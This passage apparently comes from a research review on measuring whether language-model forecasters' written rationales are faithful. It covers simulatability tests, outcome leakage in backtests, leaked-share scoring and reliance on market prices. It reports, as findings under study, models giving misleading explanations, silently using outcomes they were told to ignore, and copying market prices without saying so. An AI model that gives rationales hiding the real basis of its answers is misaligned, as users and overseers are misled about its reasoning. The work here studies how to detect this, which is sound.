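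### Who can run these checks

| Method | What a tester needs |
|---|---|
| Probe | the model's activations, and thousands of answers marked right or wrong |
| Activation patching | the ability to replace activations during a run, and enough computing power for many runs |
| Natural language autoencoder | the model's activations, and two more copies of the model trained for the task |
| CIE-Scorer | the model's weights, and a simplified version of the model for tracing influences |
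| VERITAS | the activations of an open model, and texts labelled faithful or unfaithful |

Users of Claude, GPT or Gemini receive text but no activations, so only the developers can run most of these checks on the strongest commercial forecasters. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released autoencoders for four open models, the largest of which is Llama 3.3 70B. VERITAS can replay a closed model's rationale through an open model, but it then reads the open model's activations, not those of the model that made the forecast.

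## Testing whether an explanation predicts what the forecaster will do

A test based on the predictive definition of faithfulness needs only the text a model produces, so anyone can run it on a commercial model. An observer reads a question and the model's answer, then predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question, once without the model's explanation and once with it. The observer tries to match the model's answer, even when that answer is wrong. A faithful explanation should make the prediction more accurate.

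Mayne and colleagues developed a version of this test partly because newer models increasingly ignore hidden hints, which leaves hint-based tests with less to detect. Anthropic retired its own hint test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Measuring the gain

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) writes the two predictions as

$$\hat{y}_1 = P(x, y, x'), \qquad \hat{y}_2 = P(x, y, e, x')$$

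Here $P$ is the observer, $x$ is the original question, $y$ is the model's answer to it, $x'$ is the altered question and $e$ is the explanation. The observer can be a person or another language model, and *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* used both.

Mayne and colleagues summarise many such predictions in a single figure, the normalised simulatability gain:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

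$A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the shares of answers that the observer predicts correctly with and without the explanations. Suppose an observer predicts 75 of 100 answers correctly without explanations and 82 with them. The gain is (0.82 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75) = 0.28, so the explanations removed 28% of the observer's errors. A gain of 1 means that the observer predicted every answer correctly with the explanations, 0 means that they did not help, and a negative gain means that the observer predicted less accurately with them. The measure is unstable when the observer already predicts almost every answer correctly without explanations. If 98 of the 100 predictions were already correct, one more would produce a gain of 0.5.

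### Eighteen models and seven datasets

Mayne and colleagues tested models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Five language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, served as observers. The study used 1,000 pairs of questions from each of seven datasets. Three of the tasks take the form of forecasts: whether an employee will leave soon, whether a patient's breast cancer will return, and whether a bank's customer will take up a savings product. The others concern heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

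If the altered question is too different from the original, the observer needs information that the explanation could not be expected to contain. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from earlier work, a model's reasoning is that a hummingbird weighs 2 grams and a pea weighs 1, so the hummingbird is heavier. That reasoning doesn't help an observer predict how the model will answer if asked whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill.

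For six datasets, Mayne and colleagues therefore paired each record with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. They first grouped numbers into bands, such as ages 31 to 40, and made sure each group of neighbouring records contained both outcomes. Using existing records avoids impossible cases, such as a patient in her thirties who went through the menopause after 40. However, the employee records are artificial, and a program generated the moral dilemmas.

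Explanations helped observers predict all 18 models, with normalised gains from 11.0% to 36.5%:

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

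Very small models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger or stronger models showed no clear benefit. For the Qwen models, short explanations written for the user helped observers more than the full chain of thought, which was about five times as long.

No explanation could have brought the gain to 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. Mayne and colleagues estimated the maximum possible gain by asking two models every altered question many times. An observer that always predicted the model's most common answer would have reached a gain of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were about 35% for both, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

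### Explanations that misled every observer

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading it. They list the rate of highly misleading explanations for ten models. It ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B, and was 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

One of these cases is the moral dilemma in which GPT-5.2 changed its choice when the sexes were swapped. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same two answers and also cited a principle of not actively causing harm.

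The label is slightly too strong for the whole group. It applies when all five observers are wrong after reading the explanation, but some may have been wrong before reading it too. A model that answers partly at random will also sometimes contradict an accurate explanation. A stricter count would include only cases where observers had predicted correctly before reading the explanation.

Few of the misleading explanations seem to hide a social bias. In the income task, changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely. In the cancer task, misleading explanations were 1.83 times as common when the two patients differed in whether they had received radiation therapy. The degree of malignancy had the largest effect on the models' answers, but changing it did not make misleading explanations more common.

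The average gain also varied by task, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Gemma 3 12B had a gain of −30.4% on the dilemmas, so observers would have predicted better without its explanations.

### What the observer already knows

An observer can predict many of a model's answers just by answering the questions itself, without learning anything about the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined this problem with models that sort texts into categories, such as a person's occupation. Half of the test cases were ones the model had got wrong, so an observer that always gave the true category would score 50%. But observers that knew only the task and the category names scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they often made the same mistakes as the model.

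Explanations added little to this, and their content sometimes made no difference. One method described what the model associated with dentists as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the category. Observers scored 71.2% with either method on a set of texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

When Poché and colleagues hid the category names, an explanation that only revealed which hidden label stood for "surgeon" beat every genuine explanation, although it contained nothing about how the model decides. Their observers had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so stronger observers might make better use of explanations.

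Mayne and colleagues measure the gain after subtracting what the observer can predict unaided, but the result still depends on the observer. Their figures imply normalised gains of about 33% to 36% for the three weaker observers and about 23% to 24% for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The weaker observers were especially prone to predicting a change when the model's answer stayed the same. They did so in 30% to 39% of such cases without the explanation and 15% to 20% with it. A firm argument for the original answer might be enough to produce this improvement, because it would encourage the observer to expect that answer again.

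This matters for forecasts because two competent forecasters often agree, so an observer that makes its own forecast of the central bank's decision will often come close to the model's number. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases where the model is wrong. Before the outcome is known, a tester could instead include more questions on which the model and the observer disagree.

### From yes-or-no answers to probabilities

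Mayne and colleagues scored only yes-or-no answers, which would miss any change in a forecast that does not cross 50%.

A version for probabilities could replace the share of wrong predictions with the average distance, $D$, between the number the observer predicts and the number the model gives:

$$\text{gain} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{with}}}{D_{\text{without}}}$$

If $D$ is the share of wrong yes-or-no predictions, this is the same as the original formula. In the earlier example, the gain is again 1 − 0.18/0.25 = 0.28. With probabilities, the central bank model might forecast 0.70 on the original question and 0.58 when the hiring article reports strong growth. An observer predicts 0.66 for the second forecast without the rationale and 0.60 with it. The distance falls from 0.08 to 0.02, so the gain on this question is 0.75. A real test would average the distances over many questions before calculating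 the gain.

The tester would also have to run each question several times. If single forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.04, even an observer that knew their average exactly would typically miss a single forecast by about 0.03, which would hide much of the improvement in the example. Averaging 16 runs would reduce the typical miss to less than 0.01.

Repeated runs would also help test explanations that express uncertainty. In one dilemma with equal numbers of deaths, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily. A single answer to the altered question cannot confirm or refute this, but a series of answers would show whether the choice varies. Mayne and colleagues suggest comparing the distributions of the model's and the observer's answers, either by sampling both repeatedly or by reading the answer probabilities directly.

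Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, come partway towards such a test. They look for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real user prompts, edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30. An observer estimates the probability that a given edit will change the behaviour. An edit counts as having an effect only if it changes the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the test leaves out edits with effects between 15 and 50 points. These thresholds are far too coarse for forecasts, where many interesting changes are below 15 points.

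Finally, the tester would need suitable related questions. Employee records fit in a table, so it is easy to find two that differ in only a couple of entries. But questions about world events come with articles and prices, which the tester would have to edit or match by hand while keeping each altered version believable.

### Explaining a forecast of a series of numbers

*XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first tests of this kind for time series, which are numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as a country's yearly tourist arrivals. The forecasters included two standard statistical methods, ARIMA and ETS, and three neural networks, including DeepAR, but no language models. A different system, GPT-4, wrote the explanations post hoc, after seeing both the past data and the forecast.

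The direct test works as follows:

1. The forecaster receives the past data and produces a forecast.
2. The explainer receives the past data and the forecast, and writes an explanation.
3. GPT-4 receives the past data and the explanation, but not the forecast, and predicts what the forecast was.
4. A program measures the distance between the prediction and the real forecast.

An explanation can do well here merely by describing the forecast. "The forecast falls gently and then levels off" makes the numbers easier to guess, but gives no reason why the forecaster expects them to fall. Aksu and colleagues therefore added a "synthetic" test that uses the explanation on new data:

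1. The forecaster and the explainer produce a forecast and an explanation, as before.
2. GPT-4 reads the explanation and writes a short program that generates a new series to fit it.
3. The forecaster makes a forecast for the new series.
4. GPT-4 predicts this forecast from the new series and the old explanation, and a program measures the distance.

Both tests measure the distance between two forecasts as an average percentage error, which ranges from 0 for identical forecasts to 2. The error at each point is the difference between the two values divided by the average of their absolute values.

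As a check, Aksu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 explanations of a random forecast. These are the results of the direct test for DeepAR on the tourism data:

| What GPT-4 received with the past data | Error |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.455 |
| An explanation of a random forecast | 0.341 |
| An explanation of the real forecast | 0.291 |

The right explanation reduced the error by 0.164, but an explanation of a random forecast reduced it by 0.114. About 70% of the improvement (0.114/0.164) therefore required no information about the real forecast. The same calculation for the other forecasters and datasets in the direct test gives 43% to 92%. Aksu and colleagues suggest that the text helps because they designed it to aid forecasting. It summarises the trend, the cycles and the typical size of the changes in the past data, and GPT-4 probably forecasts better when it doesn't have to work these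 out itself.

A random explanation is a much better baseline than no explanation. The right explanation removes 36% of the error compared with no explanation, but only 15% compared with a random one. Even that 15% could come from the explanation describing the forecast's shape.

The choice of GPT-4 as the observer also favoured the explanations. Aksu and colleagues considered Llama 3 unsuitable because it predicted the forecasts better without explanations than with them. Their tests therefore measure whether explanations help an observer they chose for its ability to benefit from explanations.

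As a check on the results, people drew forecasts for 20 series before and after reading an explanation. Explanations that both tests had classed as useful improved the forecasts by 5%, and those classed as not useful made them 11% worse. Agreement between the tests and people's improvement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study covered only short yearly series, and current models may read such data much better than GPT-4 did.

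### Scoring the story behind the numbers

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the reasoning behind time-series forecasts. It covers ten datasets from five fields, including solar power, web traffic, taxi journeys and share prices. A language model writes a forecast and its reasoning, and a second model, Gemini 3 Pro, compares the reasoning with a reference text. Gemini gives scores from 1 to 5 for knowledge of the field, correctness of the forecast, relevance of the events cited and consistency between the reasoning and the numbers.

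Several programs built on Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the reference texts. They searched for events during the forecast period and wrote several lines of reasoning. One program then turned each line of reasoning into a numerical forecast without seeing the true values. The process kept a text only if its forecast beat a baseline that repeats the last cycle, such as the previous week. When models received these texts, the share of forecasts that beat the baseline rose from about 40% to 57%. This doesn't show that a model's own reasoning would help as much, because the texts drew on events that a real forecaster could not have known about.

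The consistency score is the most relevant to faithfulness. For solar power, Gemini 3 Pro scored 4.88 for consistency but only 2.51 for the events it cited, so its numbers fitted its reasoning well even though the reasoning cited few of the events in the reference. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the reference was written with knowledge of what happened later. A high consistency score doesn't show whether the model derived the numbers from the reasoning or wrote the reasoning to suit the numbers.

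When Gemini 3 Pro wrote out its reasoning, its error on solar power fell from 1.037 to 0.834 times the baseline's typical error on past data, but its error on Amazon's share price rose from 0.715 to 1.114. Ahamed and colleagues blame the worse result on "narrative bias", in which a model invents a causal story about random movements and then forecasts accordingly. The story may then faithfully describe how the model reached its forecast, even though the forecast is bad.

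TFRBench would need only a small change to measure simulatability. Its programs already turn written reasoning into numbers and compare them with what happened. Comparing those numbers with the model's own forecast instead would test whether the reasoning is enough to recover that forecast.

### Drawing the rule a model claims to follow

If a model states a precise rule, a program can replace the observer by applying the rule and comparing the results with the model's predictions. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6 in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. For each of 20 arrangements, such as circles, spirals and checkerboards, they gave the model 60 points on a plane, each labelled with a class, and asked it to classify a grid of new points. They also asked it to explain its rule, and drew the class boundary that the rule implied.

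| Tasks | Predictions match the true pattern | Stated rule matches the true pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no |
| 10 | no | no |

The four tasks in the middle row are the clearest evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model classified most of the points correctly while stating a plausible rule that would have put the boundary elsewhere. The last row is harder to interpret, because Garnelo and Czarnecki compared both the predictions and the rule with the true pattern. A rule can be wrong about the data and still describe the model's mistakes accurately, so some of those ten explanations may have been faithful.

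Garnelo and Czarnecki also searched for simple methods that reproduce the model's predictions. Giving each point the label of its nearest example matched 91.0% of the model's predictions across the 20 tasks, and a related statistical method matched 91.6%. By the predictive definition, "I copy the label of the nearest example" would therefore be an excellent explanation. But they do not claim that the model calculates distances, since they observed only its inputs and outputs.

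They found no such summary for tables with more columns. The best of 252 configurations of standard methods matched only 64.8% of the model's predictions. Real forecasts usually involve many factors too, so a short rule that predicts them well may not exist.

### Predicting the answer without the cause

The nearest-example rule illustrates the main objection to all these tests, which is that an explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers without naming what caused them. Suppose a forecaster copies the market price but cites only the news, and the two point the same way on 90 of 100 related questions. An observer who doesn't see the rationales predicts 75 answers correctly. An observer who believes them follows the news and predicts 90 correctly. The rationales therefore eliminate 15 of the 25 errors, a gain of 0.60, which is well above the best result in Mayne and colleagues'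 study, even though none of the rationales mentions the price. If the news and the price conflicted on half of the questions, the same observer would predict only 50 correctly.

Mayne and colleagues answer part of this objection by comparing a model's own explanations with those of other models. If any sensible text would help, an explanation by a different model that gave the same answer should help as much. In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short tenure, while Claude emphasised her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. When the question was altered to give her a higher degree and a longer tenure, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted the model's new answer correctly when they read its own explanation and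 incorrectly when they read the other model's.

On average, though, the difference was small:

| Model family | Gain from own explanations | Gain from other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The advantage was consistent across the families and statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But outsiders achieved 88% to 95% of the gain without access to the model they were explaining. Some of that probably comes from generic help, like the benefit of the random explanations in XForecast. Some may come from outsiders correctly guessing what drove the model's answer, since most models would consider blood sugar when asked about diabetes. The comparison can't separate the two, so for most of the gain, it neither confirms nor rules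 out the objection.

Mayne and colleagues note that a model may have learned facts about its own habits during training, which could explain the remaining advantage without the model observing its own reasoning. Similarly, a person might know from experience that they tend to be pessimistic without knowing why.

A newer study by Karvonen and colleagues gives more reason for caution. It examined unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations, where the cause is harder to guess than in a table of patient data. The models' own explanations did not help observers predict the effect of editing the prompt. After the models received special training, their explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how such edits would affect themselves and each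 other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, which suggests that neither had private knowledge of its own behaviour. But both models are small, and they were trained to predict the effect of an edit, not to explain an answer, so the result doesn't rule out the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found in stronger models.

A high average gain is weak evidence about whether a forecaster copied the market. A tester should report the gain separately for questions where the news and the market price conflict. If the observer does worse on those questions with the rationale than without it, the rationale probably left out the price.

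## Rationales that hide a known outcome or a copied market price

A rationale can leave out that the forecast was influenced by a market price or by the outcome itself, which the model may know because researchers usually test forecasters on events that have already happened. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal test as asking about future events and waiting for the results, but that can take months or years. In a backtest, researchers instead pick a past date, ask the model to forecast as if from that date, and score the forecast immediately. Outcome leakage occurs when information from after that date gets into the forecast.

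Suppose that in December a tester asks the central bank model to forecast the March decision as if it were 1 March, and the model's training data included reports that the bank cut its rate. The model gives a cut a probability of 0.97 and cites falling inflation and weak hiring. Both reasons are true and were public by 1 March, so the rationale looks like good forecasting, but the 0.97 came from the reports of the cut and not from either reason.

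### How the outcome gets in

Developers publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date its training data supposedly ends. Paleka and colleagues warn that these dates are unreliable. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 normally denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When a prompt stated that the model's cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a November visit.

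The choice of questions can also reveal answers. In 2021 somebody could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the question must already have resolved and she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

Forecasters that search the web have a further problem, because search engines' date filters let newer information through. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for pages on 393 Metaculus questions, asking only for material from before each question opened. On Google, 71% of the questions returned at least one page with strong evidence from after that date, and 41% returned a page that revealed the answer. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. They found four causes:

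- **Updated pages.** A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- **Links to newer stories.** A 2016 article had a "related articles" box that mentioned a North Korean missile launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page supposedly last updated in 2020 stated that Finland had joined NATO in 2023.
- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

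El Lahib and colleagues then had the model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. They chose these questions because the answer had leaked, so the effect on an ordinary set of questions would be smaller.

### Telling a model to forget

Many researchers instruct the model to ignore anything it learned after the forecast date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 477 Metaculus questions and nine models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The instruction was to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. 201 of the questions had resolved before every model's cutoff, so the models had probably seen the outcomes in training and could only simulate ignorance. The other 276 had resolved after every model's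 cutoff, so the models' ignorance of the outcomes was real.

If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both groups of questions. Without it, they did much better on the older ones, and the instruction removed only 48% of that gap. The remaining difference in Brier score was 0.064 for the six ordinary models and 0.086 for the three reasoning models. The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because the training data contained far more about elections and wars.

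Li and colleagues also asked the models to write out their reasoning, then used GPT-4o to check the reasoning on the older questions for information from after the simulated date. GPT-4o found no such information in 98.8% of the texts by reasoning models and 98.2% of those by other models. Yet the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067, slightly larger than without written reasoning. The check seems sound, since its results matched those of human annotators on 94% of a sample of 36 texts.

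Gemini 2.5 Flash produced one of the few visible violations. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, it gave a probability of 1.00 and reported that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they did after the date it was supposed to be forecasting from. A hidden influence is harder to establish in a single case. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, arguing that wars rarely end within a year. Li and colleagues suspect that it was rationalising an outcome it already knew, but a careful forecaster without that knowledge could easily have written the same thing.

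The evidence for hidden knowledge is therefore statistical, and it depends on the two groups of questions being equally hard. Early forecasts by people on Metaculus had similar Brier scores on both groups (0.232 and 0.243), but those people could read current news. A model that followed the instruction would have to forecast events of 2025 from the start of 2023, which is harder than forecasting events of 2023. This difference in difficulty, rather than hidden knowledge, may explain some of the 52%.

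Comparing two models on the same questions avoids this problem. On questions that resolved in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, scored 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose cutoff was September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model to know the answer, DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21). This is good evidence that DeepSeek used knowledge from after GPT-5.1's cutoff, although some of that knowledge may have been of events leading up to the outcome.

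Li and colleagues attribute the reasoning models' larger gap to training that rewards both correct answers and text that looks compliant. They did not test this explanation, and a model that remembers more would also show a larger gap.

### Measuring the leaked share of a rationale

When leaked information does appear in a rationale, one can estimate how much it mattered. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, do this in four steps:

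1. **Split the rationale into claims.** Each claim is a single statement that somebody could verify.
2. **Date each claim.** A language model estimates when the claim first became public and runs a web search if the date is doubtful. A claim leaks if that date is later than the forecast date. Timeless facts count as safe, and statements of the outcome or its consequences always count as leaked.
3. **Weight each claim.** The forecaster answers the question again and again, each time with a different selection of the claims, to show how much each one affects the prediction.
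4. **Take the leaked share.** Divide the weight of the leaked claims by the weight of all the claims.

The weights are Shapley values, which come from a 1953 paper on dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. Imagine adding the claims to the prompt one at a time and recording how much the prediction changes when claim $i$ arrives. Its Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

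$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ claims, $S$ is a selection of claims without claim $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score, relative to a baseline, of the prediction made from $S$. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the claims in $S$ come before claim $i$.

Removing one article at a time can understate the effect of articles that report the same news, and averaging over orders corrects this. In the earlier case of two articles that both report the fall in inflation, the forecast was 0.70 with both, 0.69 with either one and 0.55 with neither. If the score is the forecast itself, whichever article comes first adds 0.14 and the second adds 0.01. Averaging over the two orders gives each article a Shapley value of 0.075, and the two values add up to the full 0.15 difference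 between having both articles and having neither.

The number of selections doubles with each extra claim, so Zhang and colleagues try every selection only for rationales with up to eight claims. For longer rationales, they estimate the values from a sample of at most 1,200 selections.

For the central bank backtest dated 1 March, the result might be:

| Claim | First public | Weight |
|---|---|---|
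| Inflation has fallen for a third month | 12 February | 0.10 |
| Hiring is weak | 20 February | 0.04 |
| The bank's governor told parliament that a cut was likely | 14 March | 0.06 |

Only the last claim leaks, so the leaked share is 0.06 / (0.10 + 0.04 + 0.06) = 30%. The measure ignores the sign of each weight, so the share would also be 30% if the governor's remarks had lowered the forecast by the same amount.

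In one case, Qwen3.5-35B had to forecast, as of 1 September 2018, whether Elon Musk would face sanctions for a tweet about taking Tesla private. Its rationale contained seven claims. Three described events in August. Three more concerned a settlement with the regulator, which the model placed in late August although it happened on 29 September. The last was that Musk had to pay a $20 million fine, which answered the question. The leaked share was 46%. Checking only the dates the model supplied would have missed most of the leak.

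### The control group and date-filtered search

Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to 2,769 yes-or-no questions. For 1,942 of them, the outcome was public before the cutoffs of all three models they tested. The other 827 served as a control group because their outcomes came after every cutoff, so no model could have learned them in training. The table gives the average leaked share.

| Outcome | Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
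|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cutoff | Instruction only | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Before cutoff | Date-filtered search | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Before cutoff | TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| After cutoff (control) | Instruction only | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After cutoff (control) | Date-filtered search | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| After cutoff (control) | TimeSPEC | 3.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% |

The low control figures without search show that the measure produces few false positives, but they cannot show how many leaks it misses, because those runs contained no leaks. With search, the leaked share in the control group rose to 17% or more. The models had not memorized these outcomes, so the leaks must have come from the retrieved pages, as expected from El Lahib and colleagues' results.

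TimeSPEC, Zhang and colleagues' system for preventing leaks, has the model search with a date filter and draft a forecast with a list of claims. A checker dates each claim. If any claim leaks, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which the checker also examines. The model then makes its final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question, its background and the claims that passed. On questions the models might have known, TimeSPEC cut the leaked share by 83% to 89% compared with search alone. Brier scores worsened slightly, from 0.146 to 0.161 for Qwen and from 0.158 to 0.161 for Claude.

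One of Zhang and colleagues' own cases suggests that they go too far in interpreting lost accuracy of this kind as skill that was never real. A week before the basketball player Kevin Durant signed a contract worth $41.06 million a year, TimeSPEC predicted $29.5 million. The other methods came within 0.2% of the true figure, but the contract had leaked into their rationales. However, one claim that the measure classed as clean was that league rules allowed a player of his experience about $39.9 million, so a forecaster with no knowledge of the contract could have come much closer than TimeSPEC did.

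### Knowledge that stays out of the text

The leaked share covers only what the rationale states. In another of Zhang and colleagues' cases, TimeSPEC ranked five healthcare companies by their share returns over the six months from 1 December 2019. It put Moderna first, citing the company's strong recovery during 2019, and its rationale had a leaked share of zero. Moderna did come first, because of its Covid vaccine. Zhang and colleagues treat the ranking as an inference from 2019 data, and it may be, but a model that remembered the vaccine could have given the same reasons and still had a leaked share of zero.

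TimeSPEC does not rule this out. Its last step controls what is in the prompt, but the model that reads the prompt still has everything it learned in training.

The weights also fail to measure the effect of what the model has memorized. The researchers rerun the model with different selections of claims, but the memorized information is present in every run, even when the selection is empty. If the central bank model has memorized the cut, it may forecast 0.97 with no claims, and adding claims will hardly change that. The effect of memory is then part of the baseline, which the leaked share leaves out.

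Li and colleagues' results suggest that this silent leakage is common. About 98% of the reasoning texts they checked were clean, but the models still had an advantage on outcomes they had been told to forget. Claude Sonnet 4's leaked share of 1.0% is therefore weak evidence that it made little use of known outcomes. Li and colleagues' method can detect silent leakage because it uses accuracy and ignores the text, but it works only on averages and cannot identify which rationales are affected. Zhang and colleagues' method can identify the sentence that contains a leak, but only if the model wrote the leaked information down. A backtest could use both methods by comparing TimeSPEC's accuracy on older and newer questions of similar difficulty. The only complete protection is to ask about events that have not happened yet, as ForecastBench does.

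### What the central bank rationale should have said

Questions about the future remove outcome leakage, but they often come with a market price. In the running example, where the price is 0.68 and the forecast 0.70, suppose that deleting the price moves the forecast to 0.52, while deleting any one article moves it by 0.01. The original rationale did not mention the price. A faithful one might have read:

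> The prediction market price implies a 68% chance of a cut, and this forecast stays close to that figure. Falling inflation and weak hiring also point towards a cut, though one official has urged patience. Without the market price, the forecast would be about 52%.

The system can run the question a second time without the price and print the result, so that the model does not have to guess the last figure. It should also delete all three articles together, in case they overlap.

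The model might have combined the price of 0.68 with the separate forecast of 0.52, as if the two were independent, rather than merely copying the price. Their odds, 2.125 and 1.083, multiply to 2.30, which is a probability of 0.70. Either way, the final forecast came mostly from the price, and a reader needs to know that. Someone who sees 0.70 with three news-based reasons may think the news strongly favours a cut, when the news alone barely moves the forecast from even odds.

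### How closely models follow the price

The best-known measurement comes from ForecastBench. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point. The prices were typically ten days old, so copying them was not the best available strategy.

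Newer entries on the benchmark also stay close to the market. Dominus found that one of the top 30 entries submitted forecasts within half a point of a market price 67% of the time. This may not mean that the system copied the price, because about half of the market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. If the market price is 1%, competent forecasters will probably say about 1% even if they have not seen it. The teams that submitted the systems also do not publish their prompts.

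*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also reports that most models given market data with their sources made forecasts close to the market's but avoided its most extreme probabilities. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely than Claude Sonnet 4, which tended to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100% even when the market price was that extreme.

Removing the price gives better evidence of its influence. ForecastBench runs its own baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price, and Dominus compared 2,916 such pairs. On the Brier Index, where a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50, the models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. Nearly all of the models' advantage over a constant 0.5 therefore came from the price, and their changes to it made their forecasts slightly worse on average than the price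 alone.

This does not hold for every system. Cassi AI's entry scored 76.6, above both the price in the prompt and the newer price on the day forecasts were due, which would have scored 72.3. Copying either price cannot explain that result, although Cassi's lead is not statistically significant after a correction for the 527 entries that Dominus tested. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) estimated the best weights for averaging a system's forecast with the market price. On a set of heavily traded markets, the price alone was more accurate than the system, but the best average still gave the system about a third of the weight. With those weights, a price of 0.68 and a forecast of 0.52 average to about 0.63. A forecaster that only copied the price would add nothing to the average, so this is evidence that the system had some independent information, though not of how it reached its forecasts.

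There is much less evidence on whether models disclose their use of prices, since the ForecastBench analyses compare numbers and not rationales. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes one system that did disclose it. The Financial Times tested this system on US interest rate decisions, and it did about as well as the market. In its rationale for the April 2026 meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Before the September 2025 meeting, it had named two of them, CME FedWatch and Polymarket. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, uses the case to argue that such systems lack judgement of their own, but the rationale gave readers the disclosure they needed. Some human experts on ForecastBench also disclosed their use of prices. One wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

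To measure disclosure properly, a tester could run each question with and without the price, keep the cases where the forecast changes by more than it normally varies between runs, and count how many of the rationales written with the price mention it. Deleting the price from the prompt may not be enough, because crowd forecasts can also reach a model through its training data or searches, as Paleka and colleagues point out.

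A false price avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose the tester changes the price from 0.68 to 0.40 and the central bank forecast falls from 0.70 to 0.43, almost as much as the price. If the rationale still discusses only inflation and hiring, it leaves out the main influence on the forecast. If the forecast instead stays at 0.70, the model may not have used the price, or it may have found the real one elsewhere, so the tester would also need to check the model's search results.

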